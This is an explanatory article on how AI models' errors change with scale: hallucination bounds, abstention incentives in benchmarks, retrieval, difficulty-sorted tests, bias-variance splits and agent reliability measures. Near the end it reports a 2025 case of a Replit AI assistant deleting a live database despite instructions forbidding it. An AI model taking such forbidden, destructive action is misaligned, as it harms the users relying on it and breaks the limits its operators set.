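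The line fitted the existing models very well, but they spanned a factor of only about 300 in size. The forecast extrapolated so far beyond that range that a small error in the slope would change the forecast greatly. If each tenfold increase in size had added a third more points than estimated, the required size would have been about fifty times smaller. The forecast also assumed that developers would keep BLOOM's training method and change only the size.

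Models have since learned many obscure facts without growing nearly that much. The evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts, and the models cannot search for the answers. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. In November 2025 the best models answered 39% correctly. GPT-5.5 later reached 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists an accuracy of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

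Anthropic has not published the size of Fable 5.2, but a model with 10^18 parameters would fill a million one-terabyte disks even at one byte per parameter. So most of the improvement must have come from something other than the growth in model size that the forecast called for. Kandpal and colleagues had suggested some possibilities, such as training on the same text several times or focusing training on important facts.

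This is not a strict retest, because AA-Omniscience doesn't record how many training documents mention each fact, and a fact that only experts know may still appear in hundreds of them. The forecast may still hold for BLOOM's training method, but it looks far too pessimistic about how soon AI systems would know obscure things.

### Facts that training never supplied

Some facts will be missing from the training text, however good the training method is. When asked about one, a model can answer "I don't know" or make up a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

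Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that has only learned to imitate text must produce them. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a text contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two private individuals'. Two of the ten statements concern people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. Turing's estimate is that the next statement has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody who has not appeared at all. (Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a large text gives a good one.)

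So the facts seen once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised them. They show how many other facts it has never seen. If the model names a date for those people as often as the training text would, it will nearly always be wrong. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text.

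For birthdays, m is 364. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms are each about 0.5 percentage points, so the error rate must be at least 19% if δ is zero. With a million examples, the third term is nearly 12 points and the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%. The minimum drops only because the proof is weaker with less data, so we should not expect the model to make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable program could keep errors down to about the singleton rate, so for large N the bound is nearly exact.

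For the same reason, even the best possible model in Feldman's illustration of memorisation errs on about 15% of cases. About 17% of new cases are of kinds absent from the training data, and a guess among ten labels is wrong nine times in ten.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so the bound is the same for a larger model trained on the same text. More text helps only if it lowers the singleton rate, and new text also brings new facts that appear once. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier general bound that no longer implies a minimum error rate once the training text is large enough. *Innovation* (2026) explains that they needed an extra assumption about the probabilities of facts to remove this dependence on size.

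### How abstaining escapes the bound

The bound depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated, meaning that it gives the answers it rates as likely about as much total probability as they have in the training text. This does not mean that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Initial training tends to produce this kind of calibration. If the total were too high or too low, rescaling the probabilities would lower the model's loss, so training pushes the model to correct the mismatch.

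A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors. It imitates ordinary text very poorly, since a sentence about someone's birthday usually goes on to give a date. Its δ is therefore large, and the formula no longer guarantees any errors. The theorem thus applies to models after their initial training on text. Further training could in principle remove the errors by teaching a model to abstain, but it could not supply the missing facts.

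Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to teach abstention, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while one gave partial credit. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and subtracting

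t/(1 − t)

points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right is above t. A model that is 30% sure of a date gains 0.3 points on average by guessing under the usual rules. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and the same guess loses 0.4 points on average. With a threshold of 90% the penalty is nine points and the guess loses six.

### Knowing more and guessing less

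AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and guessing separately. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

or, roughly, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions on which a user would receive a false answer. The table works this out for three models from Jackson and colleagues and for Fable 5.2, which took the newer and harder version of the test. Its hallucination rate is an estimate from the accuracy and net score that Artificial Analysis published.

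| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave false answers noticeably more often. Haiku answered less than half as many correctly as either, yet it gave fewer false answers than both. Fable 5.2 gives few false answers mainly because it answers so many questions correctly, and on the rest it still guesses more often than not.

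Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4% on the new version. It therefore gives false answers to at most about 4% of all questions, however many it knows, while Fable 5.2 gives false answers to about 12%. LFM3-1.7B, which judging by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that among open models, accuracy clearly rose with size but hallucination rates did not consistently fall.

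Companies have also reduced guessing sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (The Decoder) reported that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy does not appear to have improved between those two models, since only Gemini 3 Pro made the top three for accuracy on a later leaderboard.

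A model's error rate on obscure facts can thus fall because it knows more or because it abstains more often, and for some purposes the difference matters a lot. If a doctor asks about a rare drug interaction, "I don't know" is much safer than an invented answer, but the doctor still needs to find out. Abstaining can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. AA-Omniscience's original overall score gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. A model that refused every question would have come fourth out of the 36 models tested in 2025.

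Hallucination rates also need to be compared with care, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, and these differ between models. For Fable 5.2, they are 21% of the questions, probably among the most obscure. A model that knows less is also judged on easier questions, which may make it easier or harder for the model to recognise when it doesn't know the answer.

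### Looking facts up

A model that can search for documents doesn't have to remember every fact. In retrieval, a program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the text the model reads before answering. Kandpal and colleagues first tested the ideal case by giving models from the GPT-Neo family the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. Accuracy rose dramatically, most of all on rare facts, because rarity had made those facts harder to remember but no harder to read. The usual pattern reversed, and the models now did better on questions with fewer relevant documents, as people did.

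They then replaced the perfect paragraph with the top three results from BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The models still improved at every level of rarity, especially on rare facts. But BM25 was somewhat less likely to find the answer when the fact was rare, so part of the models' disadvantage on rare facts remained.

An invented example shows why the curve flattens. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions about common facts correctly from memory, but only 10% of questions about rare ones. Search finds the right passage for 85% of common facts and 70% of rare ones, and the model then reads the answer correctly 75% and 80% of the time, respectively. When search fails, the model answers from memory. With search, its accuracy is 73% on common facts and 59% on rare ones, so the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 14. About two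 thirds of the remaining errors on rare facts (27 of 41 points) happen when both search and memory fail, so improving either would reduce them.

Finding obscure facts can be harder in practice than in this experiment. Every question in the experiment had an answer on Wikipedia, but many obscure facts appear only in a local archive or a single obituary, if anywhere. If a little-known person shares a name with a famous one, the best-matching passages will probably be about the famous one, and the model may then give a wrong answer and cite a source for it.

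Models also need background knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and abbreviations in a question, and models are more likely to lack that understanding in obscure fields. A model that doesn't recognise its own ignorance may not search at all. Learning to say "I don't know" is therefore useful even when the answer is easy to look up, because the model can use the same judgement to decide when to search.

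## How public models improve on test items sorted by difficulty

Researchers can sort facts by how often text mentions them, but most other questions need a different measure of difficulty. Some researchers ask people which questions are hard, while others check which ones small models get wrong. These methods sort questions differently, and studies using them have produced conflicting results on whether errors on easy questions disappear first.

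### Easy questions that larger models still got wrong

Zhou and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that errors on easy items do not disappear first. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the BLOOM family. Some had only gone through initial training on text, and developers had also fine-tuned the others.

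The questions covered five areas, each with its own measure of difficulty:

- additions of numbers with up to 100 digits, graded by the number of carries
- anagrams of words with 3 to 20 letters, graded by length
- questions about the largest city near a given town, graded by how little known the town is
- science questions from elementary to graduate level, graded by human ratings
- editing tasks such as reformatting data or shortening an agenda, graded by the length of the text and the amount of change

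In the first of two human studies, participants tried to answer such questions and judged how hard they were. Zhou and colleagues used these judgements to put all five measures on one scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people likely to fail. An anagram of "fee" scores 18, one of "quoting" 50 and one of "acknowledgements" 97. They then asked the models every question in 15 phrasings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, excuses and text that does not address the question.

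In almost every area, models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder. Larger and newer models gave more correct answers overall, but GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. Users could not pick a level of difficulty below which a model would reliably be right, as they could if easy errors vanished first. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

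Two features of the test make this less surprising. Models read text in fragments that often contain several letters, while people see each letter, so even a short anagram can be hard for models. In geography, a question about cities near Toronto already has a difficulty score of 92, so most people would probably fail even the questions about famous places.

The fine-tuned models avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers largely replaced the avoidant ones. Among the models without fine-tuning, the share of wrong answers rose considerably with training compute. When these models avoided a question, their output was mostly text that could not pass for an answer, and seldom an admission of ignorance. But users who notice irrelevant text at once may miss a plausible mistake.

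The second human study tested how well people spot such mistakes. Participants labelled each model answer correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They accepted wrong answers too often for safe use in almost every case, even when the questions were easy. The exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, where anyone can see whether a word uses the right letters. People could tell which questions were difficult, but they did not reject more answers to those questions. Most participants were not experts, so the result may not hold for a doctor checking medical answers, for example.

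### Replies and later tests

When the paper appeared in September 2024, the newest model it tested was more than a year old. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected experts' reactions. Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly difficult for language models and that few people use them for these tasks. Pablo Haya Coll tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview, a new OpenAI model trained to reason, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed.

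Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published their own examples from o1-preview and three other recent models. o1-preview correctly unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The examples were hand-picked and Haya Coll's check was informal, so neither shows how common such errors were.

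Later studies were more systematic. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used puzzles that people find easy but tedious and that a program can generate at any size. The leading models of the time failed at every kind of puzzle once it was large enough. The researchers were looking for tasks with this property, so the result does not show how common such tasks are in ordinary work. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on subtly altered versions of the same instructions. Even GPT-5, the most reliable model, scored 18.3% lower on these than on the original test. Newer and larger models generally did better, but scale was not the only cause. Llama 3.3 scored 71.0 and its predecessor 57.1, although both have 70 billion parameters.

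*Humanity's First Exam* comes closest to a retest on the models of late 2026. It contains 136 original questions and three variants of each, with tasks ranging from sorting a list to counting the mugs in a picture. At least three out of four people solved each original question, and every question had been answered incorrectly at least once by an earlier model. The 18 models in the main comparison got between 69% and 98% right on a single try. Individual people scored 90.8% on the original questions. Twelve of the models did better than that on the full set, even though the selection favoured people over models.

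Larger models seem to do much better on these questions. GPT-6 Luna, a small and fast model, got 25.2% wrong, eight times the 3.2% for GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model of the same generation. Neither model helped to select the questions. The larger models rarely make slips in simple text procedures, the failures most like those on Zhou and colleagues' easy items. An AI judge attributed 132 failures to such slips, and 111 of them came from the five smallest models. About three quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which the 2024 study did not use. Models therefore still make errors on easy items, but mostly on items unlike those in that study. The exam has no hard questions, so it cannot show whether errors on those fell by a larger or smaller factor.

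Some developers have also reversed the decline in avoidance: Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, rarely guesses.

### Questions on which models first get worse

Accuracy on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, stays almost flat over a wide range of training compute and then rises sharply. Wu and Lo (2024) studied this pattern in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, using the results of 56 models. They sorted the questions by how badly small models did on them to see how accuracy on easier and harder questions changes within the flat range.

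Accuracy only records whether the model's favourite option is right, so they used a finer score,

score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right option, as a share of its total for all the listed options. A perfect answer scores 0, and a blind guess among four options scores −0.56. A question's difficulty is its average score across all the models too small to have reached the sharp rise. Wu and Lo then divided the questions into ten equal groups.

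As models grew, their performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose in a U-shaped curve. Their performance on the easiest questions followed an inverted U and then rose steadily. These early changes roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the size where models started to improve on both kinds of question. Five other tests showed similar patterns, some more clearly than others.

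One question in the hardest group asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Small models gave this answer an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question did not contain "doesn't". Wu and Lo conclude that small models don't account for the negation. A model that has learned some physics but doesn't account for the negation will do worse than one that guesses, and a larger model that does account for it will do better. This kind of explanation comes from research on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The figures only partly support this explanation, because the small models also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", which would be wrong even without the negation.

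The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may also have produced some of the pattern. Suppose the smallest models give each of four options 25%, while slightly larger ones give 40% to the first option and 20% to each of the others, whatever the question. Between the two sizes, the score rises from −0.56 to −0.36 on questions whose first option is right and falls to −0.64 on the rest, while the overall average barely changes, from −0.56 to −0.57. Sorting by average score would label the first group "easy" and the rest "hard". When still larger models stop favoring the first option, scores fall back on the "easy" questions and recover on the "hard" ones, which gives an inverted U for the "easy" group and a U for the "hard" group.

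Any tendency that small models share, such as ignoring negations, could have this effect. The later improvement on both groups must have another cause, because a model that ignores the content of the questions cannot average above −0.56 when the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions.

Sorting questions by difficulty still helped with forecasting. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the sharp rise, and averaged the curves. On three tests, this predicted the rise better than the usual method of fitting a single S-shaped curve to accuracy.

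### Hard pictures

Image recognition makes it easier to study difficulty separately from rarity. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes with the same number in each, so the hardest classes are no rarer than the others. Those classes, such as boys and girls or maple and oak trees, are hard because they look alike. The table compares the smallest and largest networks of one design, which have 22,000 and 4.7 million parameters. The last row gives the exponent of a power law drawn through the two error rates.

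| | Five worst classes | Five best classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, smallest → largest | 10.2% → 52.6% | 78.3% → 94.0% |
| Error rate, smallest → largest | 89.8% → 47.4% | 21.7% → 6.0% |
| Fall in percentage points | 42.4 | 15.7 |
| Errors fall by a factor of | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Odds of error fall by a factor of | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Exponent α | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Alnemari and colleagues emphasise that the worst classes gain most from scale. This is true both in percentage points and in odds, which adjust for those classes' very high starting error rate. But the error rate itself falls half as steeply for the worst classes as for the best, and the worst classes' share of all errors rises from 7.7% to 9.6%. Alnemari and colleagues also warn that small models will lose accuracy on rare classes first, but their experiment cannot support this because it did not vary rarity.

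The study also checked whether larger networks fail on the same pictures as smaller ones. The smallest and largest networks both failed on 35% of the pictures that either got wrong. Alnemari and colleagues take this as a sign that scale changes which pictures cause errors. However, the overlap is low because the smallest network makes more than twice as many errors. The two error rates imply that the smallest network also failed on about 87% of the pictures that the largest got wrong. Two copies of the smallest network with different random starting points share only about 83% of their errors. The largest network therefore made few new errors, and chance could account for them.

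Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, graded pictures by how long people need to see them to recognise the object. They showed 4,771 photographs of household objects for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asked viewers to choose the object from a list of 50. A picture's difficulty is the shortest time at which at least half of the viewers were right. The hard pictures show objects that are partly hidden, badly lit or otherwise atypical. People in a laboratory recognised nearly all of the hard pictures in ten seconds, but the accuracy of most models dropped steeply as difficulty rose.

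Mayo and colleagues studied scale by comparing how models perform on ImageNet, whose photographs come from the web, and ObjectNet, whose pictures people took at home to make the test more varied. Models do worse on ObjectNet, whereas people do about equally well on both. In most model families, larger versions narrowed this gap on easy pictures but barely on hard ones. The exception was CLIP, which learns from pictures together with text.

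The other families may still have improved on hard pictures, because the gap between the two datasets stays the same when errors on both fall by the same number of points. For example, if errors on hard pictures fell from 60% to 40% in ImageNet and from 80% to 60% in ObjectNet, the gap would still be 20 points.

Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, tested whether models that recognise a hard picture also recognise easier ones. They generated pictures at three levels of difficulty, such as a golden retriever in full view, partly hidden, or buried in leaves except for its snout and one eye. In about 80–90% of cases, models got a harder picture right only if they also got the easier ones right. But a model that recognises 95% of easy pictures, 85% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones would fit this pattern 88% of the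 time by chance, even if its errors were unrelated. The result therefore may not contradict the scattered easy errors in Zhou and colleagues' study.

### School problems and competition problems

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, compared two sets of maths problems. GSM8K contains word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH contains harder ones from competitions. The researchers gave 128 problems from each set to Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and fitted the curve

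−log(pass@k) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant and E is the part that more compute does not remove. When a model solves nearly every problem, the left-hand side is almost equal to the failure rate.

With 10,000 tries per problem, α was about 0.38 on the school problems in GSM8K and 0.58 on the competition problems in MATH, so ten times as much compute divided the removable part by 2.4 on GSM8K and by 3.8 on MATH. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the faster improvement on the harder set to its greater room for improvement, since the models already solved nearly all the GSM8K problems in 10,000 tries. However, E, the part that more compute does not remove, was about zero on GSM8K and 0.45 on MATH. On the fitted curve, the success rate on MATH can therefore never exceed e^(−0.45), or 64%, while the limit on GSM8K is about 100%.

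The limit may not be permanent. For a single try on GSM8K, the same formula gives an E of about 2, which would cap success at 14%, but current models routinely solve such problems. E therefore describes the Pythia models and their training better than it describes the problems.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues compared percentages of correct answers, which tend to rise more on hard items when easy ones have little room to improve. This lack of room cannot fully explain their result, because the LLaMA models could still have gained more than 40 percentage points on the easiest items.

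The definition of difficulty probably matters more. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did worst on maths and symbol puzzles and best on pictures, while models did the reverse. Original questions that all four people solved were also no easier for models, which got 89% of them right, compared with 93% of those that only three people solved. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that, within a single area, human difficulty predicted errors well. These findings are compatible, since adding digits makes a sum harder for both people and models but doesn't show whether models find sums harder than counting mugs.

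A set of questions that people find easy will include some that are hard for models. Suppose half of the set is also easy for a model, and its error rate on that half falls from 2% to 0.2% as it grows. On the other half, which might be short anagrams, the error rate falls only from 60% to 50%. The error rate on the whole set drops from 31% to about 25%, so errors on easy questions seem to persist, even though they fell tenfold on the half that was easy for the model. Sorting the questions by the models' own results separates the two halves, and errors on the easy half then disappear first almost by definition. That may be the better way to study how models learn. But users usually have only their own sense of difficulty when they decide what to give a model, so errors on questions that people find easy matter more to them.

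The studies also cover very different ranges of scale. The small models behind Wu and Lo's thermodynamics figures took fewer than about 3 × 10²² operations to train, fewer than the smallest LLaMA model in Zhou and colleagues' study. As in the quantization model, the answer depends on which sizes we compare. Comparing two models from the falling part of the U would show inverse scaling on the hardest questions, while comparing two larger ones would show steady improvement.

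## Whether models get the same item right every time

Two models with the same error rate may need different remedies, because one may always miss the same questions while the other occasionally misses any of them. Asking again can help with occasional errors, but not if the model always gives the same wrong answer.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a question has options A to D and the right answer is A. One model picks B every time. Another picks A on half its tries and spreads the rest evenly over B, C and D. In statistical terms, the first model's error is all bias, while the second's is mostly variance.

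To calculate the two parts, write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so that the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a single try is the squared distance between the model's answer and the right one, which comes to 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Averaged over many tries,

error = bias² + variance

where bias² is the squared distance from the model's average answer to the right answer, and variance is the average squared distance from its individual answers to its average answer. The first model has a bias² of 2 and no variance. The second has an average answer of (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which gives a bias² of 1/3 and a variance of 2/3. Two thirds of its error therefore comes from variance.

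Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call this fraction error-incoherence. This section uses the term "variance share" instead. They mainly use a logarithmic version of the split, but the squared version gives similar results.

A model can have a high variance share and still make few errors. If a model errs on an item with probability e, and always picks the same wrong option when it does, its variance share on that item is 1 − e. The share is 50% for a model that errs on half its tries and 99% for one that errs on 1% of them, so almost all of a very good model's errors may be inconsistent.

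### What larger models still get wrong

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of open models that reason before answering, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They collected 30 answers to each of 5,700 MMLU questions, three with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before the question. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples as well as the randomness in picking words. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, so length served as a measure of difficulty.

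Larger models did better in every group, and performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups. Variance fell quickly on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it fell much more slowly, and more slowly than bias. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy, and elsewhere they describe the share of error due to variance on those questions as constant or rising. They report the same pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

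These rates of decline also help us judge whether errors shrink as fast on hard questions as on easy ones. If bias falls by the same factor on all questions, but variance falls by more than that on easy questions and by less on hard ones, total error falls by a larger factor on the easy questions. This table illustrates the effect with invented figures.

| | Easy questions, smaller → larger model | Hard questions, smaller → larger model |
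|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 6 → 2 | 30 → 10 |
| Variance | 6 → 1 | 30 → 20 |
| Total error | 12 → 3 | 60 → 30 |
| Variance share | 50% → 33% | 50% → 67% |

Error falls by 30 percentage points on the hard questions and by 9 on the easy ones. Proportionally, though, it falls more on the easy questions, to a quarter of its original level, compared with half on the hard ones. The faster improvement on hard questions in the Qwen3 study is therefore presumably faster only in percentage points.

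Wrong answer keys may have affected the results on easy questions, because they produce consistent "errors" that look like pure bias. Hägele and colleagues assume that all the keys are right. Large models make few real errors on easy questions, so faulty keys could account for much of the bias that remains there. If so, real errors on easy questions fell even faster than the measured errors did. But sorting questions by the largest model's reasoning may understate its progress on the hardest group, because that group is made up of the questions this particular model had trouble with.

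The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger networks' paths led to the right place on average but still scattered around it. This task has no mislabelled answers, so the result supports the idea that variance can shrink more slowly than bias, at least when a model has to take many steps in a row.

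### Long reasoning and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues gave GPQA questions and programming tasks to three stronger models: OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The more these models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so difficulty could explain why longer answers are less consistent. To check, the researchers compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer ones were still clearly less consistent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Yet telling a model to reason for longer raised its accuracy, and it slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of heading in an unpromising direction, which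 leaves the model needing more words to reach an answer. A larger allowance, by contrast, gives it more chance to notice and correct a mistake.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But consistent errors can still be common even as variance accounts for a growing share of error, and the tests used questions whose intended answers were clear. The researchers warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, the resulting bias would remain after greater capability had removed the other errors.

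### Asking several times

If errors are scattered, a user can reduce them by collecting several answers and combining them, which researchers call ensembling. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group,

error = bias² + variance/E

Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, and bias did not change. For the larger model in the table above, averaging five answers would cut the error on hard questions from 30 to 14, and averaging twenty would cut it to 11, but averaging more could not bring it below 10.

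Users usually need a single answer, so they might ask a model several times and take the most common one. Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 11 tries is right about 75% of the time. If the model picks the right option only 40% of the time, the same vote is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single try. Voting therefore helps on hard cases only if the model's most common answer is usually right, and a user who doesn't know the right answer may have no way to tell whether it is.

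A reliable way to check answers removes this difficulty, because the model then needs only one good answer among several attempts. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, the most effective remedy was to generate several answers and reject unsuitable ones. This made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more reliable than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

Ensembling is much harder when a model acts. A doctor can ask a model for ten diagnoses before choosing a treatment, but an agent that has sent a refund to the wrong customer can't go back and try nine more times. Hägele and colleagues therefore call ensembling impractical for most sequences of actions in the world. An agent could still take a vote among several samples before each action, or rehearse the whole task in a copy of the system if the copy behaves like the original. Both methods use several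 times as much computation.

### Easy questions in families

*Humanity's First Exam*, released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, groups its 544 elementary prompts into families of four to test consistency as well. The versions in a family differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

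The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across a whole family, their scores dropped to an average of 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Faisal. None of the five had a family on which it always failed.

Much of this drop follows from the single-try error rate. If a model has a 3% chance of error on each of four answers, and the errors are unrelated, it gets all four right about 89% of the time. The family score is useful for showing how a small error rate adds up over repeated use, but a lower family score doesn't necessarily mean the model has an additional weakness.

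Error rates on these questions also overstate how often models fail easy tasks in general, because an original question qualified only if it produced at least one error when five earlier models each tried it four times. A question that every model gets wrong once in a hundred tries had an 18% chance of qualifying, compared with 88% for a question that every model gets wrong once in ten tries. Reviewers then kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd.

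Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures, the source of most wrong answers, than with text and symbols. This may be because reasoning longer about a picture is of little use if the model has misread it.

The instruction-following study avoids selecting for failures. It used all 541 prompts from an existing test and made sets of ten similar prompts, for instance by rephrasing a request, adding a harmless extra instruction or changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450". GPT-5 got 95.9% of the original prompts right and, given the 18.3% drop mentioned earlier, passed all ten prompts in about 78% of the sets. If its errors were unrelated and all the prompts were as easy as the originals, it would have passed all ten in only about 66% of the sets. Its errors therefore cluster on certain instructions. If the altered prompts are harder than the originals, the clustering is even stronger.

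Smaller models generally lost more. Qwen3's smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 61.8% lower on the full sets than on the original prompts. But accuracy did not determine consistency. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranked 17th of 46 models on the original prompts and 7th on passing all ten.

### Do agents become more dependable as they improve?

In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite this case to show why the share of tasks an agent completes is not enough to judge it. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

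- consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources
- robustness: whether the agent copes with technical faults, changed data formats and rephrased instructions
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures
- safety: how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. The agents attempted each task five times.

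Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their results better. But they still often succeeded on one run and failed on the next run of the same task, and on GAIA their confidence became no better at separating successes from failures.

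The measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If better training raises an agent's success rate on a hard task from 0% to 50%, its consistency on that task therefore falls from 1 to 0. Only further progress, from 50% to 100%, restores the full score. This could partly explain why consistency improved so little, and why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The chance of succeeding on every run, pass^k, doesn't have this drawback, because it rises whenever p rises.

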